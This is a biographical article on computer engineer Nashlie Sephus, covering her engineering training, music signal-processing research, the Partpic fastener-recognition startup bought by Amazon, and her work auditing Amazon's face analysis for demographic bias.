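# Nashlie Sephus: A Professional Biography

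## Engineering studies in Mississippi and Georgia, to 2014

Nashlie Sephus is an American computer engineer from Jackson, Mississippi. She works at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, on responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness, privacy and governance. She has built recognition systems and, since 2019, has also tested such systems for unequal treatment of different groups of people.

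### Jackson and Mississippi State

Sephus grew up in a household of women where money was tight and the family did its own repairs. On the Association for Computing Machinery's podcast, ACM ByteCast (2024), she traced her curiosity about how things work to jobs such as changing ceiling fans. Maths was her best subject, and she had played the piano since she was nine. Nobody in her family was an engineer, and the word made her think of people who worked on trains.

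In the summer after eighth grade, probably 1999 since she finished high school in 2003, Sephus went to an engineering camp for girls at Mississippi State University, sponsored by the Society of Women Engineers. A teacher had told her about it. (Sephus said in one interview that the teacher taught science, but a later profile says maths.) She told the CodeNewbie Podcast, an interview show for people learning to program, that she had been to maths and science camps before, but none had singled out engineering. This camp covered the branches of engineering in turn. On the day for computer engineering, which combines a machine's electronics with the software that runs on it, the girls worked with Lego robots, and Sephus found that typing letters and numbers into a computer could make a physical object move. The mentors were women studying engineering, and she kept in touch with a few of them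 through high school. She told The Institute (2021), a magazine of the engineering association IEEE, that being in an all-girls group took away the feeling of "being the only one".

The camp gave her a direction but taught her very little programming. When she left high school, she hesitated between music and engineering, then chose computer engineering, naively by her own account. In her first university coding class, she was convinced that everyone else already knew how to code. When the class split into groups, often nobody picked her. She was afraid that asking questions in class would make her look stupid, so she took them to her professors' office hours. She also relied on Donna Reese, a dean at the college. She was often the only woman or the only African American in a course, and sometimes the only American. She told CodeNewbie that she finished among the top three in her class.

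Paid work made her much more confident. For about two years she alternated terms at a company with terms at the university through a cooperative education program. She recalled that classes still felt like a struggle, while the work came more easily and she could see its purpose.

Sources differ slightly on the name of the degree. The Institute has "electrical and computer engineering", but the university is the better authority. *Amazon manager to give Engineering Innovation Talk* (Allison, 2018), an announcement from the university's engineering college, gives a bachelor's degree in computer engineering, awarded in 2007, and Mississippi State University's alumni magazine, *ALUMNUS Spring 2022*, agrees. The confusion may have started with the university, since its *Bagley honors 2019 class of Distinguished Fellows, selects Emerging Leader* (2019) calls her an "electrical and computer engineering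 alumna".

### Voice dialling at Delphi

Between her first degree and graduate school, in about 2007 or 2008, Sephus took a long internship at Delphi, a car-parts company that designed the Bluetooth radios in the Toyota Camry and other cars. She remembers the office as being in the Midwest, and Face2Face Africa reports that she interned at Delphi in Indiana. Drivers could place a call by speaking the digits into a microphone in the car, and the team had to test whether the system recognized them correctly. Colleagues kept choosing Sephus's voice for the test. She had a southern accent, and the system always got certain numbers wrong when she said them. She found this funny, but she also concluded that the product was "pretty much useless to me", since she could not rely on it to dial her own number or her mother's. It made her wonder whom the designers had in mind.

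The way speech recognition works helps explain how a car radio can fail for one driver and work for the next. Speech recognition relies on a machine learning model, a program that learns patterns from examples and uses them to label or predict new cases. For spoken digits, the examples, called training data, are recordings labelled with the digit the speaker said. In a typical form of training, the program reduces each recording to measurements, such as how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and uses them to compute a score for every digit from zero to nine. If the correct digit does not score highest, the program adjusts its internal numbers so that the correct digit will score a little higher next time. After many rounds, it can score a new recording and output the digit with the highest score.

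Such a model's pattern for "nine" therefore depends on the nines in its training data. Many southern speakers pronounce the vowel in "nine" and "five" as something close to a long "ah". If nearly all the recordings came from people who do not, a southern speaker's "nine" may consistently be closer to the pattern for another digit. Road noise causes errors for every driver, but this error would affect speakers with a particular accent. A systematic difference in how well or how favourably a system treats different groups of people is called algorithmic bias.

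Similar accuracy on single digits can hide a large difference in how often a system recognises whole phone numbers from two groups of speakers. Suppose, for illustration, that it recognises 99 per cent of digits from one group and 90 per cent from the other. A ten-digit number goes through only if all ten digits are right, which happens about 90 per cent of the time for the first group (0.99 to the tenth power) and about 35 per cent for the second.

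Unbalanced training data is usually the suspected cause in such cases. Amazon Science's *AWS releases code to help reduce bias in machine learning models* gives it as one reason models produce different results for different populations, and adds that other factors can be responsible. Sephus warns that an equal amount of data for each group does not guarantee equal results. For instance, one group's speech may vary more from person to person, or its recordings may be mislabeled more often.

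The cause of the failure at Delphi remains a guess, because Sephus does not name the digits or describe the recordings used to build the system. She also does not say whether the company fixed the fault. One speaker can show that the system fails, but to learn how often and for whom, the team would have needed many southern speakers and a comparison group. Sephus told the story in 2024, after five years of testing AI systems for bias, and may have given it more weight than it had for her as an intern. After Delphi, she moved into music analysis.

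### Georgia Tech

Sephus had a graduate fellowship from the National GEM Consortium, which supports African American, American Indian and Hispanic American students in engineering and science. According to I&T Today, the award covered full tuition and came with paid internships and a job placement at Delphi after the doctorate. Asked what it had meant to her, she said the income gap and the digital divide gave a sense of "how critical" the money was for a Black woman. According to the consortium's *Nashlie Sephus, Ph.D*, she spent the year after her doctorate at Exponent, a technical consulting firm in New York, so her career did not begin at Delphi. It also lists earlier internships and research stays, including ones at IBM, two branches of General Electric, the University of California at Berkeley and Kwangwoon University in Seoul.

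Sephus entered the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta in 2008. The school was close to her family and strong in digital signal processing, the mathematics of measuring and altering signals stored as numbers on a computer. She told VoyageATL that she earned a master's degree in 2010. She completed her doctorate in 2014 under Aaron Lanterman and David Anderson.

Sephus chose her topic because of Shazam, then a new phone app that named a song from a few seconds of sound. She wanted to know how it worked, which led her to music information retrieval, the field that extracts facts about music from recordings. She and her friends played Guitar Hero, a video game in which players press buttons in time with a song's guitar part, and she also imagined a program that would split any song into guitar, drums, bass and other parts and turn them into a playable game. She found that graduate school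 was "not really about creating a product", but the harder problem of separating and recognising the sounds in a recording was a proper research subject, and it continued to interest her.

### The dissertation

Her dissertation is titled "A framework for exploiting modulation spectral features in music data mining and other ...". Data mining here means automatically extracting information from recordings. A modulation spectrum describes a sound by how its loudness fluctuates at each pitch.

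Take a steady tone at 440 Hz (440 vibrations a second, the A to which orchestras tune) and let its loudness pulse five times a second. As a formula, the sound is

x(t) = [1 + m cos(2π · 5t)] · cos(2π · 440t),

where t is time in seconds and m, between 0 and 1, sets the depth of the pulsing. The second factor is the tone itself, which engineers call the carrier. The bracket is the slow rise and fall in loudness, the modulator.

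1. Split the sound into frequency bands. The computer cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, say 50 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and applies a Fourier transform to each, which measures how strong the sound is at each frequency. A window of 50 milliseconds can tell apart frequencies roughly 20 Hz from each other.
2. Follow the loudness of each band over time. In the band around 440 Hz this gives 100 values a second, and they rise and fall five times in that second. Bands far from 440 Hz stay near zero.
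3. Measure how fast the loudness fluctuates. A second Fourier transform, this time of the loudness values, finds a peak at 5 Hz.

The result is a map with ordinary frequency on one axis and rate of fluctuation on the other. The pulsing tone appears as a spot at 440 Hz and 5 Hz, with another at 440 Hz and 0 Hz for its average loudness. A steady tone would produce only the 0 Hz spot.

The windows in the first step must be short enough to capture the pulses but long enough to separate neighbouring notes. A one-second window would average over five pulses, and the fluctuation would disappear from the loudness values. Windows of 5 milliseconds would show the pulses clearly, but the bands would be about 200 Hz wide, and the A would merge with the B next to it at 494 Hz. Earlier work had concentrated on fluctuations in loudness. *Exploring frequency modulation features and resolution in the modulation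 spectrum* (Sephus, Lanterman and Anderson, 2013) examines how resolution affects the way changes in pitch, such as a singer's vibrato, appear on the same map. With narrow bands, a tone that swings between 400 and 480 Hz moves in and out of neighbouring bands, so several of them pulse. A band 200 Hz wide can contain the whole swing, and its loudness then hardly changes. The paper lays groundwork by describing the settings that make both kinds of fluctuation visible and suggesting why the features may be useful for data mining.

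The dissertation builds on this. Engineers had developed these tools mostly for filtering speech. Music information retrieval had meanwhile grown quickly, which Sephus attributed partly to researchers' wish for methods that use the particular character of musical sound, rather than methods borrowed from speech. With the same aim, she proposed a framework for extracting modulation features and applied it to three tasks: source identification (working out which instrument or voice produced a sound), source separation (splitting a mixture into its component sounds) and audio synthesis (creating sound, for which carriers and modulators can serve as raw material). Unlike the digit recogniser described above and most of what she built later, her methods for the first two tasks are "unsupervised", meaning they look for structure in the signal without labelled examples of each instrument.

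Sephus explains separation with the cocktail party problem. A person in a room full of conversations can listen to one speaker and ignore the rest. A computer with a single microphone receives only the sum of all the voices, one number at each instant. Infinitely many combinations of voices would produce the same sum, so the computer needs a further assumption to choose among them.

A program can use modulation to separate instruments that are playing together. A note from an instrument contains a series of frequencies, for example 440, 880 and 1,320 Hz, which tend to grow louder and softer together. If these pulse five times a second while a second instrument's frequencies, at 494, 988 and 1,482 Hz, pulse seven times a second, the program can group the frequency bands by pulse rate and rebuild each instrument from its own group. The method has trouble when both instruments fluctuate at the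 same rate or have frequencies in the same band, and both happen often in an ensemble playing in time and in tune.

Barker and Virtanen also used this assumption in *Blind Separation of Audio Mixtures Through Nonnegative Tensor Factorisation of Modulation Spectograms*, and they too separated single-microphone mixtures without training data. They arranged a recording's modulation information in a three-dimensional block of numbers and approximated the block as a sum of simpler components, each with a pattern that recurs across frequencies. The program adjusts the components until their sum is as close as possible to the original block.

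Almost all of this mathematics also applies to data other than sound. A recording is a line of numbers, a photograph is a grid of them, and a video is a series of grids. A Fourier transform that measures how quickly air pressure changes over time can also measure how quickly brightness changes across a picture, where fine stripes give a high frequency and a smooth wall a low one. Sephus learned this in practice during her doctoral years, when she also worked on speech, images, video and brain signals. She said on ByteCast that once the data are in the right format, it is "exactly the same math", though she added that some techniques suit some kinds of data better than others. By 2013, while still a student, she was applying it to photographs of screws and bolts as a part-time developer for Partpic, a startup that Jewel Burks (now Jewel Burks Solomon) had founded in Atlanta.

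## Partpic and visual search at Amazon, 2013–2019

### Founding and first prototype

Jewel Burks Solomon had the idea for Partpic while working in customer service at McMaster-Carr, a distributor of industrial parts. She had left Google in California to be closer to home, in Atlanta. In WRIIT's *Ditching Silicon Valley for Atlanta Was Huge*, a repost of an interview with the business magazine Inc., she recalled that customers often did not know what a part was called or how to describe it. She said 40 per cent of callers had no part name or number, according to Hypepotamus' *Gadgets gizmos aplenty whozits whatzits galore*. She had also struggled to find a tractor part for her grandfather, a farmer, according to Morgan Stanley's *8 Tips to Selling Your Tech Startup* (2020). Visual search, which finds a product from a photograph instead of typed words, would let customers identify a part without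 having to describe it or phone for help.

Burks Solomon founded Partpic in 2013 and was its chief executive. Hypepotamus names Troy Nunnally and Jason Crain as her co-founders. Nunnally, another Georgia Tech engineer, was the chief technology officer in September 2014, according to the Georgia Tech College of Engineering's *CoE Alumni Win Accenture Prize Disruptor Award* (2014). Sephus, who was not a founder, met Burks Solomon through a mutual friend and began by helping part-time while she finished her doctorate.

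Sephus wrote the first prototype in her room in a couple of weeks. It used an older technique called "bag of words". In image recognition, this usually means finding small distinctive patches in a photograph, such as a corner or a piece of screw thread, and matching each to the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary of patches. The program then counts how often each entry occurs, ignoring its position, so a screw has high counts for thread while a washer has counts for curved edges and none for thread. It labels a new photograph as the part with the most similar counts. Sephus had 10 to 20 images of each part and probably fewer than a hundred parts. She told the CodeNewbie Podcast that she was on her couch with a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when the code finally ran to the end and recognised a screw.

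After her doctorate, Sephus joined Exponent, a consulting firm in New York. Meanwhile, Burks Solomon used the prototype to raise money. Capps (2015), in *LaunchTN 36:86*, put the total that July at just over $1.5 million, and UPI (2015) named Comcast Ventures and Steve Case's Rise of the Rest fund among the investors. Partpic had also won $100,000 in Rise of the Rest's pitch contest and $36,000 in another contest.

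Sephus remembers Burks Solomon calling her in New York to say that they had the money and needed her as chief technology officer. She took a pay cut and moved back to Atlanta in 2015, according to Innovate Mississippi's *PartPic*. Ivan Walker, a childhood friend from Jackson whom she had brought in as a contractor in 2013, became a full-time employee in 2015.

Sephus's job at Partpic was her first in management. She told ACM ByteCast that a manager has to be "a little bit of a mother, a little bit of a counselor" and a motivator, because the company depends on people working at their best. She also had to learn how to raise capital and make a business case, which she had hardly studied in graduate school. At the consulting firm, she had often been the only woman in meetings and felt that nobody heard her. At Partpic, with Black women as chief executive and chief technology officer, she felt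 there was "no glass ceiling". She compared herself to Shuri, the young Black woman who leads technology in the film *Black Panther*, and said she could work without anxiety or impostor syndrome. Nunnally is a man, and Sephus described a team of men and women of different ages and backgrounds, so The Institute is wrong to call Partpic an "all-Black female" startup.

### From photograph to catalogue

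Partpic's customers were parts distributors, which paid a licence fee and a usage fee for the software, according to Gust's *Partpic, Inc*. The fullest technical account is *Imaging system for imaging replacement parts* (Crain, Burks and Sephus, 2018), a patent the company applied for in March 2015. Patents often describe possible designs as well as finished ones, but Sephus described the same main steps in interviews.

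1. Photograph the part. The user lays it on a plain background, preferably white, with a penny beside it.
2. Classify it. The program first decides whether the part is a fastener, then whether it has a head or is round. A fastener with a head is a screw, bolt or rivet, and a round one is a nut or washer. Each answer rules out a large share of the catalogue.
3. Measure it. The penny supplies the scale, and the program works out the length, width and number of threads per inch.
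4. Search the catalogue. The program compares the type and measurements with those of parts on sale and ranks the matches. For a screw, thread count, length and width matter more than the shape of the head. The user sees the best few matches and where to buy them.

Sephus thought the third step set Partpic apart from other image recognition companies. A photograph alone does not show an object's size, because a small screw close to the camera looks the same as a large one further away. The team wanted a reference object that every user would have. They considered credit cards, which raised privacy problems, and dollar bills, which are often wrinkled or torn, before settling on the penny. Partpic automated a calculation that people already did by hand with coins. Iowa State University Extension's *How Coins Help with Digital Diagnosis* (2015), for example, recommends coins to people photographing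 plants and other specimens.

A penny is 0.75 inches across. If it spans 150 pixels in the photograph, the scale is 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200 pixels per inch, and a bolt 400 pixels long measures 400 ÷ 200 = 2 inches. For another coin, the program only has to look up a different diameter in a table.

The program can use the same scale to find the thread count. Shops commonly sell quarter-inch bolts with either 20 or 28 threads per inch, and a nut made for one will not fit the other. At 200 pixels per inch, the ridges are 10 pixels apart on the first bolt and about 7 on the second, so a program can tell them apart. If the user stands so far back that the penny spans only 30 pixels, the ridges are only 2 and 1.4 pixels apart, too close to count reliably.

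The calculation assumes that the coin and the part are equally far from the camera. If the penny is 10 inches from the lens and a 2-inch bolt is 9.5 inches away, perhaps because it rests on something, the bolt appears about 5 per cent too large and its length is calculated as 2.1 inches. Folio (2023) describes the same problem in medical photography, where a skin lesion often lies in a different plane from the flat ruler beside it.

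Tilting the camera also distorts the result. At 30 degrees from overhead, a bolt that points away from the camera shrinks to about 87 per cent of its length in the picture, or 346 pixels. If the program takes its scale from the penny's full width, still 150 pixels, it calculates a length of 1.73 inches. The tilt can be detected because the penny's outline becomes an oval about 130 pixels high, but the outline doesn't show when the bolt is closer to the lens.

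How much these errors matter depends on the sizes in the catalogue. The program described in the patent allows for measurement error and looks for the closest match. If bolts are sold in quarter-inch steps, a 2-inch bolt measured at 2.1 inches is still matched correctly, but if it is measured at 1.73 inches, the program selects a 1.75-inch bolt and the customer receives the wrong part.

### Training images and the patent

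Partpic needed many labelled photographs of each part for its training data. A team training a program to recognise cars can download most of its pictures from the web, but Sephus found that many fasteners had few pictures online, and that those were often poor. Partpic's team therefore photographed the parts itself, in different positions and under different lights, to anticipate how customers' pictures might look.

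The variety mattered because many parts are nearly identical. Sephus's example was the carriage bolt, which looks much like a hex bolt from some angles. The two are easy to tell apart from above, because a carriage bolt has a smooth domed head and a hex bolt has a six-sided one. From the side, most of the picture is the same threaded shaft, and the bolts differ only in the outline of the head and the short square section under the carriage bolt's head. A model trained only on views from above would never have learned to use those details.

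By 2014 the team was using Caffe, then a leading software toolkit for training neural networks. Neural networks learn which visual details separate one category from another, whereas the bag-of-words method relies on image patches found by a fixed procedure. Neural networks usually need more examples, and the collection grew to several hundred parts. Training even a small model took days, sometimes almost a week.

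The patent's 20 claims, which define its legal scope, all cover a stand for taking such pictures. A gripper holds the part in front of a camera mounted on two pivoting arms. One arm moves the camera in a circle around the part, and the other changes the angle of that circle. Stopping every 30 degrees gives 12 pictures per circle, and the operator can then repeat the circle at the next angle. Crain, Burks and Sephus also suggest shifts of about 5 degrees, so that the program can recognise parts that customers photograph slightly off centre.

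The US patent office granted the patent in September 2018 to A9.com, the Amazon subsidiary that had by then taken over Partpic. The patent's claims do not cover the recognition or measuring software, which appears only in the description, so the Institute overstates the matter when it calls Partpic's algorithms "now patented". Patent Leaderboard's *Nashlie Sephus*, with data to September 2025, lists no other US patent in her name.

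### The sale to Amazon

In May 2016 Sephus gave a talk about Partpic at Rework, a conference in Boston for startups working on image recognition. She spoke in place of Burks Solomon, who had another engagement. When Sephus came off the stage, an Amazon employee from the audience told her that his company was interested, and he called after the conference.

Partpic was trying to raise more money at the time. In *Startup Acquisition Experience*, Burks Solomon recalled that she was discussing an investment with Amazon when it offered to buy the whole company. The deal moved too fast for her to seek rival buyers, though offers from other investors helped push up the price. Amazon did not disclose the amount.

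Sephus has said that the sale came three months after her talk, which would mean August. Innovate Mississippi dates it to November 2016, and WABE's *Amazon Is Growing Its Offices In Atlanta* also places it late in the year. The sale seems more likely to have been completed in November. Sephus told the CodeNewbie Podcast that Amazon spent months examining the business and interviewed the whole team, so the three months may cover only the time to an agreement. The number of staff who moved is also uncertain. Burks Solomon, who as chief executive was better placed to know, says that all but one of 15 employees joined Amazon, while The Institute counts Sephus and 10 colleagues.

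She had always expected to sell Partpic one day but thought it still had room to grow. She blamed the early sale mainly on the difficulty of raising money, and partly on bias among investors. Some had urged the company to move to Silicon Valley, which Sephus calls the worst advice she ever received. Atlanta was cheaper, and Georgia Tech supplied good engineers. But staying there may have limited the company's fundraising, since Burks Solomon said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tech gurus with Atlanta ties hit it big* (2025) that she could not raise as much as her peers in Silicon Valley.

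### Part Finder

The team stayed in Atlanta, in a new A9.com office. Sephus's first job at Amazon was software development manager for visual search. Side Hustle Pro's *From Founder to Acquisition* gives Burks Solomon's title as Team Lead for Visual Search, which suggests that she led the group at first and Sephus managed its engineers. ACM ByteCast later introduced Sephus as a former leader of Amazon's visual search and augmented reality team.

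Their main task was to turn Partpic into a feature of Amazon's shopping app. They kept their images and data but had to rebuild almost all the software to run on Amazon's systems. Burks Solomon found the process hard. The team struggled to get the resources it needed, and the executive who had championed it left about nine months after the sale.

The feature, Part Finder, appeared in the iPhone app in June 2018, about 18 months after the purchase. Amazon did not announce the launch but confirmed it in July, after the technology news site TechCrunch noticed it. TNW's *Amazon's new tool tracks down odd parts* (2018) reported that it could identify more than 100 types of fastener, which by Amazon's estimate represented thousands or even millions of parts. The larger numbers are plausible because each type comes in many sizes. If each of 100 types came in 10 widths and 10 lengths, there would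 be 10,000 products, before counting differences in thread or material.

Amazon's part finder still used a penny. Retail Dive described customers placing one beside the fastener and following instructions on how to position the camera, which reduces errors from tilting it. Customers usually still had to choose the head style and the type of screwdriver slot themselves. 9to5Mac's *Amazon iPhone app adds AR 'part finder'* tried the feature on a machine screw, a wood screw and a self-drilling screw, and got accurate lengths for all three. A few scans failed at first, then worked when the tester moved closer or changed the angle. The test was very small and did not include the nearly identical bolts that had worried Sephus.

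It is unclear whether Part Finder still exists. Amazon now suggests its general camera search to shoppers who need an appliance part but do not know what it is called. That search looks for the best visual matches across the store, and without a coin or another indicator of scale, it cannot reliably tell a small screw from a larger one of the same shape. According to Burks Solomon, everyone who built Part Finder has moved on to other work. Sephus left visual search for Amazon Web Services in 2019.

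## Testing Amazon's face analysis for bias, from 2019

### The outside audits

Sephus's new job followed a public dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's commercial service for analysing images and video. Its face analysis function estimates attributes such as gender from a picture of a face. In January 2019 two researchers reported that Rekognition misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of other people.

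Their method came from an earlier study of Amazon's competitors. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in the spring of 2017. Existing collections of test faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three grades as lighter and the last three as darker. They then calculated subgroup error rates, the share of wrong results within a group defined by two or more traits, such as darker-skinned women.

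*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three services from "Gender Shades" on the same portraits in August 2018 and added Amazon's Rekognition and a service from a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service misclassified, excluding pictures in which it found no face.

| Service and year of test | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
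|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| Amazon Rekognition, 2018 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |

Rekognition's 31.4 per cent error rate for darker-skinned women means that it misclassified about 85 of 271. These women made up 21 per cent of the portraits but accounted for about 77 per cent of its errors. By August 2018 the three companies in the first study had all released new versions, and their error rates for this group had fallen to 17 per cent at IBM, 4 per cent at Face++ and 1.5 per cent at Microsoft. Rekognition's error rate was roughly the same as its competitors' had been a year earlier. The competitors' quick progress suggests that the problem was fixable, although they may have tuned their services to portraits of this kind.

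To check whether better photographs from the European parliaments had produced the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits involved darker-skinned women. But the researchers warned that skin colour itself might not be the cause, since it could be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a man or woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

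### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the findings. Matt Wood, a senior manager for AI at Amazon Web Services, pointed out that the audit had tested face analysis, whereas police forces used face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. He also said that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not applied the 99 per cent confidence threshold that Amazon recommended to police. According to Wood, Amazon had tested a newer version on more than 12,000 pictures and found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how accurately it classified gender.

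Wood was right that the tasks differ. A gender classifier chooses between two labels. A recognition program turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for other faces. It may compare two photographs, for example to unlock a phone, or search a database for a suspect. A program can be good at one task and bad at the other, so the 31 per cent figure does not measure how often Rekognition would match a darker-skinned woman to the wrong person.

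In March 2019 a group of researchers published a reply defending the audit. Its 26 initial signatories included the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They argued that face analysis and face recognition use related methods, so a large bias in one is a reason to worry about the other, and that no law required police to follow Amazon's recommended threshold. They asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Buolamwini (2019) cited the reply in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, her testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that May. She noted that a gender classifier could be right half the time by guessing, while a recognition system may have to pick one face out of millions.

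Later that year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs. When the programs compared two photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program. The results support the researchers' general concern, but Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing.

The objection about confidence is harder to dismiss. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the August 2018 audit found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident. A strict threshold prevents errors, but if most of the answers it discards concern darker-skinned women, the service will fail to give them an answer more often than it does for other people.

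### Hair length

Sephus told the CodeNewbie Podcast in 2019 that she had joined Amazon Web Services' AI ethics team a few months earlier to work on a new initiative called "Fairness and Faces". On ACM ByteCast in 2024, she said Amazon had wanted her to investigate the disparities reported in "Gender Shades". She seems to have meant the follow-up study, since only that one tested Amazon. She said her team reduced the disparities and found that hair length was causing them, which nobody there had expected.

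Her account seems to conflict with Wood's statement in January that the newer version showed no significant difference between ethnic groups. Both may be right, because a comparison of ethnic groups can miss a problem with short-haired women if the test pictures include few of them.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM had already noticed, in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), that most of the darker-skinned women whom the company's classifier took for men had short hair. The classifier correctly classified 75 per cent of short-haired and 92 per cent of long-haired darker-skinned women, compared with 90 and 99.5 per cent for lighter-skinned women. In the parliamentary portraits, 72 per cent of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46 per cent of the lighter-skinned women.

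As a rough estimate from these figures, the classifier correctly identified 80 per cent of darker-skinned women (0.72 × 75 + 0.28 × 92) and 95 per cent of lighter-skinned women. If only 46 per cent of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, it would have correctly identified 84 per cent of them (0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92). Equal hair lengths would therefore have closed about 4 points of the 15-point gap.

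Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. The gap remained, and one of these classifiers correctly classified 81 per cent of lighter-skinned women and 66 per cent of darker-skinned women. The researchers concluded that hair length was not the main cause, and suspected differences in lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up. The experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but not that hair has no effect on a service's results when the whole head is visible.

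Amazon researchers found stronger evidence for the role of hair length. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used artificial faces so that they could change one feature and keep the rest as similar as possible. An image generator produced 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People recruited online described each picture, and their judgement of its gender counted as the correct answer. The researchers kept 5,335 faces after removing unrealistic and ambiguous pictures, and those of children and teenagers.

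They tested two classifiers, and both made more errors on women with shorter hair. Changing the skin tone had no consistent effect. Hair length and skin tone are correlated in the parliamentary portraits, so researchers who ignore hair can mistake a bias about hair for one about skin. One weakness of the method was that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman, which may have made those women easier to classify and hidden some effect of skin tone.

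Both teams found that skin colour by itself has little effect. They disagree about the effect of hair, perhaps because the IBM team removed it while the Amazon team changed its length. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) supports the Amazon team's finding, listing hairstyle among the main reasons earlier studies found lower accuracy for women.

This makes Sephus's explanation plausible but does not confirm it for Rekognition. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained their own classifiers and left out commercial services, partly because companies can change them without notice. Sephus did not co-write the paper and is not thanked in it, though she worked with one co-author, Pietro Perona, and had recommended a talk he gave on bias.

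Her claim that the disparities shrank has less support. Neither she nor the paper gives Rekognition's error rates before and after the work. Amazon has published subgroup results for Rekognition's face matching in one of its service cards, which describe a service's uses and limits, but face matching is a different task from gender classification. There is also little outside evidence. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) describes a test that combined Rekognition's and Microsoft's results to detect facial hair. Out of 100 clean-shaven men in each group, the combination correctly classified 81 white men but only 32 African American men. Some of those errors may be Microsoft's, and detecting facial hair is not the same as classifying gender, but the result gives some reason to doubt that Amazon had solved the wider problem.

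Even if hair length were the whole cause, darker-skinned women would face more errors wherever they wear their hair short more often than other women do. The remedy would differ, though. An engineer who blames skin colour will add pictures of darker-skinned women, but the errors may continue if most of those women have long hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

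### How Sephus tests for bias

Sephus advises developers to compare error rates in small subgroups, because an average can hide them. One of her examples is women in the United States who are not native English speakers. An invented test of 1,000 faces shows the effect:

| Group | Faces | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned people | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 100 | 2 | 2% |
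| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

A company could truthfully advertise this program as 96 per cent accurate. Splitting the results by skin colour alone would show 32 errors on 200 darker-skinned people, or 16 per cent. But that figure is far higher than the error rate for darker-skinned men and only about half the rate for darker-skinned women.

Subgroups shrink quickly as a tester adds traits. Two skin colours, two genders, two hair lengths and three age bands make 24 groups. With 30 errors in 100 faces, the true error rate probably lies between 22 and 40 per cent, but with 3 errors in 10 faces, it could be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. A tester therefore has to collect enough faces in every group that matters. The tester also has to think of the right groups, because sorting faces only by gender and skin colour would not reveal an effect of hair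 length.

The labels need checking too. In 2019 Sephus's team examined face collections that other companies were already using and found labels that were missing or, as she told ACM ByteCast, "just flat out wrong". If 5 of the 100 darker-skinned women in the invented test were labelled as men, a program that classified every face correctly would appear to make 5 errors, all on darker-skinned men. Sephus recommends training the people who write the labels, recruiting them from different backgrounds and checking that their labels agree.

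Some labels have no obviously correct value. Sephus gave "short hair" and "long hair" as examples, and the two studies of hair length support her point. Each team labelled its own copy of the parliamentary portraits. The IBM team labelled 46 per cent of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired, while the Amazon team labelled almost none of them that way.

When the test finds a group on which the model does poorly, Sephus adds training data for that group instead of giving every group the same amount. She calls this equity in data, as opposed to equality. She described a workshop in which a model for reading handwritten digits kept confusing 1s and 7s, presumably because a 1 with a long upper stroke looks much like a 7 without a crossbar. The participants added examples of only those two digits to help the model tell them apart, and results for the other eight digits did not get worse.

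Sephus warns that a retrained model can do worse for groups the old version handled correctly, so the subgroup test has to be repeated after each change. Collecting more data can also be harder to justify for faces than for digits. Buolamwini told Congress that companies and researchers often collected face pictures without consent, and she wanted rules for how they collected them.

### SageMaker Clarify

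Amazon also sells SageMaker Clarify, a tool customers can use to look for bias in their own data and models. Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability* explains one of its measures, conditional demographic disparity, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed as a test that would fit European discrimination law.

The calculation subtracts a group's share of the people accepted from its share of the people rejected. For example, a hypothetical university has two departments. The first receives applications from 80 men and 20 women and admits three-quarters of each group. The second receives applications from 20 men and 80 women and admits one-quarter of each group. Overall, women are 65 of the 100 applicants rejected and 35 of the 100 admitted, a disparity of 30 percentage points.

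The conditional version repeats the calculation within each department and averages the results, giving larger departments more weight. In the first department, women are 20 per cent of both the rejected and the admitted applicants, and in the second they are 80 per cent of both. The disparity is therefore zero in each department and on average. The women fared worse overall because most of them applied to the department that was harder to get into.

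Someone still has to decide which factor to take into account. A result of zero does not prove that the university is fair, since it may have given too few places to the subject that most women choose. Hair length raises the same problem in face analysis. Adjusting for it may remove a difference between skin colours from the statistics, but the program still misclassifies the same people.

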